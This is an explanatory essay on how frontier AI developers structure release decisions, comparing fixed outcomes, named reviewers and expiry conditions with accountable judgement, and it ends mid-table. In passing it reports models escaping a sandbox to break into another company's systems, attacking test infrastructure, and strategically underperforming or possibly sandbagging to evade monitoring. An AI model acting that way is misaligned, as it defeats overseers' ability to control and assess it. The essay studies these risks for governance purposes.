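# Fixed outcomes, named reviewers and expiry conditions in frontier AI release decisions

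## What a release decision consists of

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Before offering a new model to customers, a company tests it for dangerous abilities and checks its safeguards. It also makes a release decision, the formal choice of whether to release the model, to whom and under what conditions. Since 2023 a growing number of developers have published policies on how they make this decision. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine contained conditions for halting a planned deployment, and eight contained conditions for halting development.

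The policies differ in how tightly they bind the people who apply them. A developer can limit its own discretion by listing the possible outcomes of a review, naming who decides each one, and stating when a decision expires or must be reopened. People disagree about whether developers should do this, and much of the disagreement depends on what a review looks like in practice.

### From training to general release

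OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and documented the steps leading to the release unusually well. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) divides a model's path into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances. A release gate is a review that a model must pass before it moves to wider use.

During research, OpenAI trains and tests a model in sandboxes, closed computing environments that restrict what the model can reach. Work can stop as early as this stage. In July 2026, OpenAI models other than Astra escaped their isolation during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

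A test result caused the next interruption. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. "Critical" is a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, reaching the High threshold blocks deployment until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. Reaching the Critical threshold also requires safeguards during development, whatever the release plans. (OpenAI has since begun to rewrite that framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).) The August finding therefore had consequences long before any customer could use the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release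 of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

Internal use comes next. Employees take the model out of the sandbox and use it for practical work, where it can access the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Before this step, OpenAI tests for particular failures, such as bypassing a security restriction, and replays records of earlier coding sessions to see how the new model behaves in them. For Astra, the company added "blocking" alignment evaluations, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). These test whether the model behaves as its developers intend, and the model has to pass them before it can go further.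 Astra then went through a period of restricted use before becoming more broadly available inside the company as a coding agent.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that developers often deploy their most advanced systems internally first, but disclose far less about how they decide on internal deployment than about external releases.

After internal use, a developer may give access to selected outsiders, and then to everyone. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold but that its safeguards were good enough for release. At first, only a small group of testers would get the model for advanced cybersecurity work, with a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue to follow. The general release came two days after the announcement. Limited access can therefore be a separate tier alongside general release, rather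 than a stage before it.

A developer can also withhold a model at the last gate. OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. After release, a developer that finds the risk unacceptable can still add safeguards or recall the model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes a checkpoint during training, under which no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use.

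### What the reviewers have before them

Reviewers start from capability evidence, meaning test results and other findings about what a model can do. Astra would meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it could either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that material from the public test had leaked into the training data, so it built a new set from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Experts also had the model attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in both and chained them into working attacks. These results are much closer to what the threshold describes than a benchmark score is.

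Safeguard tests measure whether the protections hold. In a set of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI also built decoy tests in which a model could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its assigned task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack it in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

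The reviewers have to use these two bodies of evidence to estimate residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. This estimate is the least precise part of the file. For example, OpenAI's published conclusion on Astra was that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, with no probability attached. Ziosi and colleagues observe that developers tend to accept or reject each risk separately, and often leave out or only imply how the risks add up to a verdict on the whole model.

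Capability tests give only a lower bound on a model's ability. A model that builds a working exploit in a clean test has shown that it can, but one that fails may either lack the ability or have been given a poor prompt, too few tools or too little time. Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do, through prompts, tools and further training. As the commentator thezvi points out in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, internet users will get more out of a model after release than even skilled testers did, so a developer should allow for this when setting its thresholds.

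A model may also do worse in a test than it could. OpenAI found that Astra, when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, could strategically underperform without being detected. This shows that the model can hide a skill, but it is little evidence of how often a model would do so unprompted. In a later case, OpenAI's own biological tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed a slight decline in some results, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. The commentator thezvi suspects in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the model recognised some tests and held back, but differences between the tests might explain the gap just as well. Either way, a reviewer who saw only one set of results would have had quite different evidence depending on which set it was.

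Safeguard tests have the opposite weakness, because a pass is weaker evidence than a failure. If a model misbehaves in none of *n* independent trials, its true failure rate can still be as high as roughly 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 clean runs, the rate could still be about one in a hundred, and even this bound holds only if the trials resemble real use. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI amended the system card to stress that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

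Reviewers who take test results at face value will thus tend to underrate what the model can do and overrate the safeguards. In one exception, a study described in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that reasoned a great deal about how they were being graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Still, the usual remedy is a safety margin between the risk that the tests indicate and the risk the developer will accept. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for this margin to cover weak elicitation, later gains in capability and safeguards being bypassed. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies often omit it.

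### Outcomes, reviewers and expiry

A disposition is a possible outcome of a release review, such as approve, approve with conditions, delay or refuse. A closed set of outcomes, or "disposition set" (not an established term in company documents), is a list that the developer fixes before the review starts and that reviewers must choose from.

*How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) gives a simple example from ordinary software, in which updates to a chat product go through three layers of tests. Each layer returns "promote" if every check passes, "hold" if some fail but at least 60% pass, and "rollback" below 60%. One rollback blocks the update, three promotes let it through, and any other combination goes to a person. Only one of the layers works as an automatic gate so far. Nobody can reduce the review of a frontier model to a pass rate, but in both settings a closed list of outcomes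 rules out improvised results such as "release now and finish the tests later", unless someone has put that on the list beforehand.

A named reviewer is a person or office that the developer designates in advance to recommend, approve or overrule a given outcome. Different reviewers can hold these powers. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Meta's rules on whether to proceed are vaguer and leave the choice between more testing, more safeguards and approval to "a leadership team". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave these rules 75% and asked for more detail on who decides and when.

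Expiry conditions limit how long a release decision stands. One kind is a fixed date. Another is a re-evaluation trigger, a change that requires the developer to test or review the model again. The change may be in the tools around the model or in the model itself, such as a set rise in effective compute (training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms, a rough measure of how far a model has advanced). The trigger may also be a post-deployment signal, which is evidence from real use that bears on whether the decision still holds, such as an incident, a successful bypass of safeguards or an outside finding. All these conditions respond to capability evidence drift, the growing gap between what a model did at review and what it, or a system built on it, can do later.

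"Expiry" has two meanings here, and confusing them can reverse the effect of a rule. A review period expires when the time allowed for a review runs out before anyone has decided. If reviewers have ten days and still have not agreed on the eleventh, the rule may treat their silence as consent, in which case the model is released, or as refusal, in which case it is withheld. If the rule does not specify which, the decision falls to whoever is in charge at the time. An approval expires when its end date passes or a specified condition occurs and nobody has renewed it.

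A duty to review a model's safety report is weaker than an expiry condition, because it does not by itself end the permission to offer the model. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a second-hand account, OpenAI reconsiders at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It also revises them when further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations raise the risk.

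### An invented decision record

A decision record is the written account of a release decision. The example below is invented, including the developer (Tarn Labs), its model (Osprey 2) and every figure.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | General release of Osprey 2 as a hosted service |
| Permitted outcomes | Approve; approve with conditions; delay; refuse |
| Outcome | Approve with conditions, 8 March 2027 |
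| Evidence date | 20 February 2027, the last day of capability testing |
| Capability evidence | Osprey 2 solved 41% of Tarn's cyberattack tasks; the capability threshold is 60% |
| Safeguard evidence | Outside testers found no general bypass in 400 hours |
| Residual risk | Moderate for cyberattacks, low elsewhere |
| Conditions | Tarn keeps the model's weights private; monitors cover all tool use; only vetted customers get the version with fewer cyber refusals |
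| Signatories | Head of evaluations (recommends); chief executive (approves); chair of the board's safety committee (may overrule, did not) |
| Expiry of approval | 20 August 2027; without renewal, only vetted customers keep access |
| Trigger A | A change that Tarn makes to the model or its tools raises the cyberattack score by 10 points or more |
| Trigger B | Someone finds a general bypass and Tarn cannot close it within 72 hours |
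| After a trigger | Tarn withholds the change or the affected function; the signatories have 14 days to decide; if they do not, the restriction stays |

The approval expires six months after the evidence date, not the signature date, so a delay in signing does not extend how long old test results can support a release.

On 3 May, Tarn's engineers finish a coding tool that gives Osprey 2 a debugger and lets it keep notes between attempts. The model has not changed. Tarn repeats the cyberattack tasks with the tool attached, and the score rises 17 points to 58%, which fires Trigger A. Tarn withholds the tool, customers keep using the model without it, and the 14-day review period begins. Because 58% is a lower bound and only two points under the threshold, the head of evaluations treats the threshold as crossed. She has the safeguard tests repeated, and they show that the monitors miss more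 in long sessions with the tool. On 12 May she recommends "approve with conditions", with the tool limited to vetted customers, and the chief executive signs. The new record has an evidence date of 10 May and expires on 10 November. If the signatories had not agreed by 17 May, the review period would have ended and the tool would have stayed off.

One reason to set an expiry date as well as triggers is that a customer could have built the same tool. Osprey 2 would still have gained 17 points, but trigger A would not have fired because Tarn would have changed nothing. The old figure of 41% would have stood until the expiry date in August forced new tests, unless the tool led to a bypass or someone at Tarn happened to notice.

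Tarn's record settles most of this before anyone knows what a delay will cost, and there are three views on whether real developers should do the same. The first is that they should, because a company that fixes its outcomes, reviewers and expiry conditions in advance will find it harder to talk itself into a release. The second is that the decision should rest on the judgement of executives who answer for the result. The reasoning is close to Microsoft's defence of qualitative thresholds, quoted in METR's survey, that they offer "important flexibility" while the understanding of risk is still evolving. The third is that the decision should be made outside the company. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes "release gate regulation", under which regulators could in time authorise the deployment of high-risk models based on independent tests.

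## The case for fixing the procedure in advance

The main reason to settle the outcomes, reviewers and expiry conditions in advance is that the evidence about a model is usually mixed, and people who want to launch tend to read it in favour of launching. By the time a frontier model comes up for release, its developer has paid for the training and told customers to expect the product, and a rival may have just launched something similar. Someone who writes the rules a year earlier does not know which model the rules will delay or how much the delay will cost.

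Without a written rule, people end up arguing about what they would once have agreed to. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI companies should honour the commitments they would have made in 2020, such as pausing if models showed what looks like deceptive behaviour. It argues that models have since done this or come close, so companies should pause. A company could reply that it would never have made such a promise, or that it has since learned the behaviour is less alarming than it sounded. Either reply might be honest, but nobody can check because no company published a policy of this kind before late 2023.

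The second advantage of a fixed rule is that outsiders can check whether a release followed it. They need to establish only whether the test result crossed the set threshold and whether the required safeguards were in place on the release date. Without such a rule, they have to judge whether the decision was wise, which takes most of the developer's evidence and a good deal of expertise.

An expiry date also shifts the burden of making a case from those who want to end a release to those who want to continue it. An approval with no end date stands until someone acts against it. An employee who thinks the tests are out of date has to find new evidence, take it to the executives and argue for withdrawing a product that people are using. Under Tarn Labs' first record for Osprey 2, ordinary customers would have lost access on 20 August unless Tarn renewed the approval, even if nobody had raised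 a concern.

### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on these ideas in 2023, explained them at length in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An if-then commitment has the form: if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if they are not. (Karnofsky is an advocate here. He now helps design Anthropic's policy, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*, a profile page.)

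His worked example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The "if" is a tripwire capability, the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. This person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A developer that cannot do both should not deploy or even keep the model, so it would probably have to pause development as its models approached the tripwire.

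Nobody can run the experiment that would settle whether a model has reached this tripwire, since it would involve making and releasing a weapon. Karnofsky suggests several substitutes. Testers can give novices laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in, or have a human expert play the part of the model over Slack to learn where novices get stuck. The cheapest and most common option is to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. These questions are deliberately much easier than the real task, so a model that fails is probably far from the tripwire, while one that passes needs a harder test. This partly addresses the problem that capability tests give only a lower bound, although a model that hides its abilities would fail the easy test too. Karnofsky therefore also suggests a buffer, so that the safeguards become due when a model seems to be getting close to the tripwire.

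One attraction of the format is that people can accept it without agreeing on when dangerous capabilities will arrive. Those who expect them next year also expect the safeguards then, and anyone who thinks they will never arrive will think they have agreed to little more than testing. Karnofsky later proposed six candidate capabilities in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024).

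When the procedure is fixed in advance, staff also know which safeguards to build. The Carnegie Endowment paper quotes Anthropic as saying that teams including security and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) had to hire heavily to have a reasonable chance of meeting the company's next set of safety requirements. If the safeguards are ready when the model is, the rule causes no delay.

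An if-then commitment is easier to check when the "then" is specific. Under OpenAI's framework as it stood in 2024, the company could not deploy a model that still rated above "medium" risk after safeguards, and could not further develop one that still rated above "high". Google DeepMind had also listed dangerous capability levels and possible safeguards, but it decided case by case which safeguards to apply at each level. An outsider could have caught OpenAI breaking its rule, but would have found it much harder to catch Google DeepMind, which had not said what would count as a breach.

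Karnofsky expects companies to race towards large commercial opportunities despite their voluntary promises, and thinks the approach will need qualified outside auditors and, eventually, regulation. He also allows for an escape clause that lets a developer drop its commitments if a competitor without any is close to building more capable models. This clause considerably weakens the argument from launch pressure, because a competitor about to pull ahead is one of the main sources of that pressure.

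### Anthropic's policy of September 2023

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) was one of the first published policies of this kind. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories, and placed its then-current models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing for early signs of autonomous self-replication. Each level had containment measures for storing the model and deployment measures for using it.

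Anthropic specified the broad testing method beforehand and promised to test at set intervals. It set the tests to trip somewhat below the level of real concern, so that a model could not easily overshoot between one test and the next. It also promised to pause training or delay deployment whenever its ability to build more capable models outran its ability to make them safe. The responses to a test were fixed as well:

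| Finding | Promised response |
|---|---|
| The model trips a test and the next level's containment measures are ready | Activate the measures, then continue training |
| The model trips a test and the measures are not ready | Pause training and analyse the risk |
| The analysis shows that the test was too cautious | Write new tests and amend the policy before continuing |
| The model is close to the next level | Resume only after defining that level and putting its containment measures in place |
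| The model has already passed the next level | Lock down the weights at once; senior staff, including the chief executive, consider deleting them |
| A released model proves more capable than its tests showed | Stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks |

This is close to a closed set of outcomes, though it deals more with training than with release. The list does not include continuing to train while the containment measures catch up. The third row leaves the most room for discretion, because Anthropic itself judged whether its test had been too strict. But it had to amend a public document first, and the board of directors had to approve any amendment after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with the power to choose some of the directors.

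The board approved changes to the policy, including changes to the tests, and received the test results, but it did not approve evaluations one by one. An employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, reported to the board and the trust every quarter and had to list any failures to carry out the policy. It is debatable whether this was much of a check, and a commentator in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* doubted that the trust would provide a meaningful one.

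Two other provisions concern launch pressure. Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause, without which its promise to pause would have meant little. It also kept an exception for emergencies, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. To use it, the company would have to consult governments and, as far as possible, make its case in public. This exception is much narrower than the escape clause in Karnofsky's paper, which a competitor's lead could trigger.

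Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) summarizes the company's original promise as not training or deploying models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The company has revised the policy repeatedly since, reaching version 3.4 with the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A company that can rewrite its own rule is bound only until it does so, but the advance commitment still lets anyone compare the old text with the new and see what the company gave up.

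### METR's sample framework

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that any developer can copy. METR wrote it from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer and based it mainly on the European Union's code of practice.

Testing starts during development, with light and possibly automated evaluations. METR suggests running them each time effective compute doubles and after each phase of post-training (the further training that turns a raw model into a usable one). It also suggests running them before the developer gives the model to new teams, connects it to new tools or relies on it for significant internal work. A new ability on a benchmark can also trigger an evaluation.

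The developer carries out the full risk assessment at least once before release, and again whenever there is a material change in what the model can do, how it tends to behave, what it has access to, or the assumptions behind the verdict on its risk. In a November 2025 revision, METR added that the developer also repeats the full assessment every six months for its most capable models on the market. One of the exceptions applies if the model's capabilities have not changed since the last report. A developer could find this hard to establish without running the tests that the exception lets it skip.

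The developer then compares the results with risk tiers. METR covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it wants at least one tier that the developer's current models have not reached. A model reaches the cyberattack tier if it can succeed half the time on challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the developer needs security that would stop most attackers from stealing the weights. Before releasing it, the developer needs identity checks on users who want the advanced cyber functions, monitoring for criminal use, and training and filters against harmful answers. If a model can automate much of AI research, the developer needs a safety case and approval from both a governance board and an outside organisation before using it even internally. METR left the manipulation tier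 blank for developers to fill in.

The developer then decides whether to proceed. It weighs the test results, the safeguards and the likely scale of harm, and adds a safety margin for what it may have missed. If any single risk, or all of them together, is unacceptable or may soon become so, the developer does not proceed, but adds safeguards and assesses the model again. If the model is already on the market, the developer restricts, withdraws or recalls it. The written justification includes the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. These are close to expiry conditions, but if one occurs, it leads to a new assessment and does not automatically end the approval.

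METR also divides up the responsibilities. A board committee oversees the process, and the heads of research or product own the risks their work creates. A manager outside research and product, such as a chief risk officer, monitors them, and internal auditors report on whether the process works. METR does not specify in the template which of these people signs the release.

The template also has a larger gap. The April 2025 version required developers to define in advance what level of risk they would accept, but METR removed this requirement in August to match the final text of the European code. A developer can therefore fix every trigger and tier, and the safeguards for each, and still decide after seeing the results whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Launch pressure is most likely to distort this judgement. METR does not present the template as a model of good practice, and stated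 in the November revision that it does not believe the framework reduces risks to acceptable levels. The template is best read as a guide to what the rules in Europe and California call for, which is less than advocates of advance commitment want.

### How the US government authorises its computer systems

The closest precedent for this is much older than frontier AI. Before a US federal agency can start using a new information system, someone has to authorise it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, set out the procedure in *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), also known as SP 800-37, Revision 2.

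Each system has an authorising official, a senior person who is accountable for it and accepts the risk of running it. The official chooses from a short list, reproduced by the software company Rise8 on its site: authorise the system to operate, authorise a set of shared security controls, authorise the use of another organisation's system, or deny authorisation. The first three apply to different kinds of request, so the official can only approve or deny any one request. The list doesn't need a separate "approve with conditions" option because every authorisation comes with terms and conditions.

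The official's decision document also has to contain a termination date or a schedule for further reviews, and any events that would reopen the decision. The authorisation expires on the termination date, and the agency then has to obtain a new one. A new official has to review the file and personally sign for the risk. An official who is unhappy with the file's contents can impose new conditions but cannot postpone the termination date. Under the same rule at an AI company, a new chief executive would have to re-sign every release approval the last one gave.

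Government agencies had to reauthorise their systems every three years under a rule that was 14 years old when GovInfoSecurity's *Abolishing the Triennial Security Reauthorization Rule* reported on NIST's efforts to replace it with ongoing authorisation. To qualify, a system first has to pass a complete review from scratch, and the agency needs a programme that continuously monitors the system's security. The authorising official then signs a new decision that removes the termination date. After that, the system is reviewed at a set frequency, and also immediately after events such as a new threat, a breach or a significant change to the system. GovInfoSecurity reported that many agencies were slow to switch.

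The precedent shows that a large bureaucracy can live with named approvers and approvals that expire. It is a weaker guide to how well the same machinery would work for AI models, for several reasons:

- Agencies assess their systems against a detailed catalogue of security controls. AI developers have nothing as mature. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper lists both how to detect a dangerous capability and how to tell whether safeguards suffice among the field's open questions.
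- A model can become more dangerous while its developer changes nothing, as the Osprey 2 example showed, so event-driven reviews may come too late or not at all.
- NIST considers ongoing authorisation impractical where much of the monitoring is manual. Expert red-teaming and laboratory trials are slow and manual, so most frontier models would probably fail this condition. A termination date suits them better.
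- An agency can switch its own system off. A developer can do the same with a model that it hosts, but if it has published the weights, letting the approval expire achieves almost nothing.
- Agencies follow rules that come from outside. A developer with a voluntary policy writes the rules, applies them and can change them.

The last difference is the most serious, and better drafting cannot remove it. The others mostly affect which kind of expiry a developer should choose.

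### The objection that rules invite box-ticking

Critics of fixed procedures worry that staff will learn to satisfy the wording and stop thinking about the risk. The NIST system offers some evidence for this. When the agency was drafting an earlier revision, it proposed to define the "significant change" after which a system needs a new authorisation. Walter Houser warned in a comment that agencies might put off valuable upgrades to avoid triggering the process. His comment is preserved in OWASP's *NIST SP 800-37r1 FPD Appendix F* (2009), a page on a software security group's wiki. He also said that the lack of a definition had led many to treat no change as significant, largely to avoid reauthorisation. This is one person's account, but both claims are plausible, and the second suggests that leaving the term undefined does not prevent avoidance either.

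Supporters of fixed rules reply that a good rule requires a result. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that meeting its higher safety levels was "not just a procedural matter". Before the company could release a level 3 model, world-class experts had to red-team it for at least many dozens of hours on each dangerous topic and fail to get seriously harmful help from it. That requirement is hard to meet without doing the work, although a company that picks its own experts and judges their findings still has some room to make the test easier.

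However, Anthropic noted in the same document that it was generally not possible at the time to produce affirmative evidence of a model's safety, and that doing so might take research breakthroughs. A rule that demands a result nobody can produce amounts to an order to stop. Supporters accept this, since they want companies to stop when nobody can show that a model is safe. But such a rule also gives the company a strong motive to rewrite it when it matters most.

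Their other reply is that the rules should change as people learn, but not in the middle of a launch. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), Karnofsky favoured building risk management the way AI companies build products, by releasing early versions and improving them. He had already acknowledged, in his Carnegie Endowment paper on if-then commitments, that many of the early tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived within a year or two. He also accepted that advance commitments do not suit every risk, and that noticing and reacting may work better for harms that build up through many small incidents. A list of tripwires would give a developer little warning of those harms.

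## The case for leaving the decision to accountable judgement

Supporters of this view think nobody understands future models well enough to write good rules for them. They think a developer should instead weigh the evidence when it becomes available, publish its reasoning and answer for the result. Anthropic began with a largely fixed procedure in 2023 and has since moved most of the way to this position. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, gives the reasons for most of these changes.

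### Fixed tests and fixed lists of controls

Anthropic began loosening its policy in October 2024 with version 2.0. Staff now had to make an affirmative case that a model was still far enough from each capability threshold, but no longer had to run tests that the policy specified. Anthropic argued that predefined tests "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative", and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. For level 3, the company also set out what the safeguards as a whole had to achieve instead of prescribing each one.

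In a year of working under its first policy, Anthropic fell short of the letter of that policy several times, according to its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). In one case, staff replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks named in the policy with a test they thought was stronger, although on one reading they should have amended the policy first. The policy also required a sixfold buffer between the tests and the real threshold, but in one domain staff relied on rough predictions because their methods could not measure such a buffer with confidence. Both cases support the complaint that fixed rules go out of date or are impossible to meet. But some tests also left out basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step before it answers. This was an ordinary lapse, and a written requirement made it easier to spot.

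| Version | Main changes | Anthropic's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | An affirmative case replaces preset tests; early self-replication skills lead to more testing, not automatically to stricter safeguards | Preset tests may miss new risks; the skills first chosen did not call for level 3 safeguards |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Adds a threshold for help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes; drops the promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Capability thresholds do not come grouped in neat levels |
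| 2.2, May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | The weapons risk comes mainly from many users bypassing safeguards, not from stolen weights |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Complete rewrite; separates company plans from advice to the industry and drops the general pause pledge | Thresholds proved ambiguous, governments acted slowly, and one company cannot provide the strongest safeguards alone |
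| 3.1, April 2026 | Clarifies the threshold for automated AI research; confirms that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust may request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | None given |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | A closer match to the threat |
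| 3.4, July 2026 | Revises the automated-research threshold again; limits who sees completely unredacted risk reports | The threshold was hard to put into practice; some information is too sensitive for a growing staff |

Anthropic narrowed the security standard in version 2.2, the same month it activated its level 3 safeguards and first had to meet that standard. The stated reason is plausible, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether a change like this came from better understanding or from the approaching launch, and supporters of fixed rules want to rule out that doubt.

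Anthropic's best evidence for its view comes from biology. Anthropic (2026) explained when it announced version 3.0 that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests does not show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. An if-then rule depends on someone being able to tell whether its condition has been met, which nobody could do in this case.

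This does not defeat the case for fixed rules, since Karnofsky's buffer would have required the safeguards anyway. Anthropic did add safeguards as a precaution. The ambiguity hurt Anthropic more when it tried to persuade others, because a company that is unsure whether its own model has crossed a threshold has a weak argument for asking its competitors and governments to act.

### Risk Reports and safety cases

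Version 3.4 still contains capability thresholds, but Anthropic no longer attaches a list of required controls to each future one. It found such lists "overly rigid" and prefers to ask what argument a developer should be able to make. For example, when a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic thinks its developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the weights. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument.

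This is the reasoning behind a safety case. Under a rule based on test scores, Tarn Labs could approve Osprey 2 simply because its cyberattack score was below the threshold. In a safety case, Tarn would also have to argue that its tests had revealed most of what the model could do, that customers could not easily add anything the testers had left out, and that the safeguards would hold if either claim was wrong. A reviewer could then have asked, before anyone had built the tool, what a customer might achieve with a debugger.

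Anthropic now applies this method in the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months. Staff describe each threat, the evidence about the models and the safeguards in place, then judge how much risk remains. They must also explain whether and why the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report. The company may make a "marginal risk" argument, which holds that its models add little to a danger that other developers' models already pose. If it relies partly on this argument when the industry-wide danger is high, it must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

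Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a long section on misalignment, meaning models with aims their developers did not intend. It rests on eight claims, which work roughly as layers:

- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so they would struggle to do serious harm unnoticed.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
- Severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour and that Anthropic has missed is very unlikely. Four separate lines of evidence support this, including experience with earlier models and an assessment of the current ones.
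- Misalignment that appears only in certain contexts would probably do little harm either.
- If any of these aims did lead towards a catastrophe, monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop it, though Anthropic is less confident of this for pervasive misalignment.
- The remaining two claims are that the threat analysis is good enough and that the risk of someone deliberately engineering a misaligned model is low.

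Anthropic also lists the ways in which the argument could fail, and includes a review of it by its own model, Claude.

A layered safety argument is convincing only if one layer can fail without the others failing too. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 5% chance of severe hidden misalignment and a 20% chance that the safeguards would miss the resulting sabotage. If the two are independent, the combined risk is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%. But a model that hides its aims well enough to pass an alignment assessment may also be good at evading monitors. If the safeguards always miss such a model, the combined risk is 5%. Anthropic recognises the underlying problem, since the limitations it lists include the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and notice more often that they are being tested. A reviewer of a safety case has to look for weaknesses that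 several claims share, which no score would reveal.

The checkpoint OpenAI proposed in September 2026 would use the same kind of argument during training. It combines accountable judgement with a fixed outcome, because people judge the argument but the run stops if there isn't one. Its effectiveness would depend on who could reject a weak argument.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator thezvi values the risk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have published, partly because they contain things that embarrass the companies. But he doubts that anyone could specify a report that a less willing developer would find hard to game. He also notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's law alongside its own policy, which shows that a company can write one document for the regulator and work from another. The objection is serious because a company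 can nearly always write an argument, while everyone can see when it misses a preset score.

### The dropped pause pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained the company's original promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped this general pledge in version 3.0, mainly because of a collective action problem, in which each party acting responsibly on its own can leave everyone worse off.

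The risk to the world depends on all the leading developers together. If one of them paused to build better safeguards and the others carried on, dangerous models would still be built. In Anthropic's words, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose much of its influence and its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

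A single company also cannot achieve some of the safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights, which describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its pledge by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the point of the policy.

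In version 3.4, Anthropic firmly promises a delay in only two competitive situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
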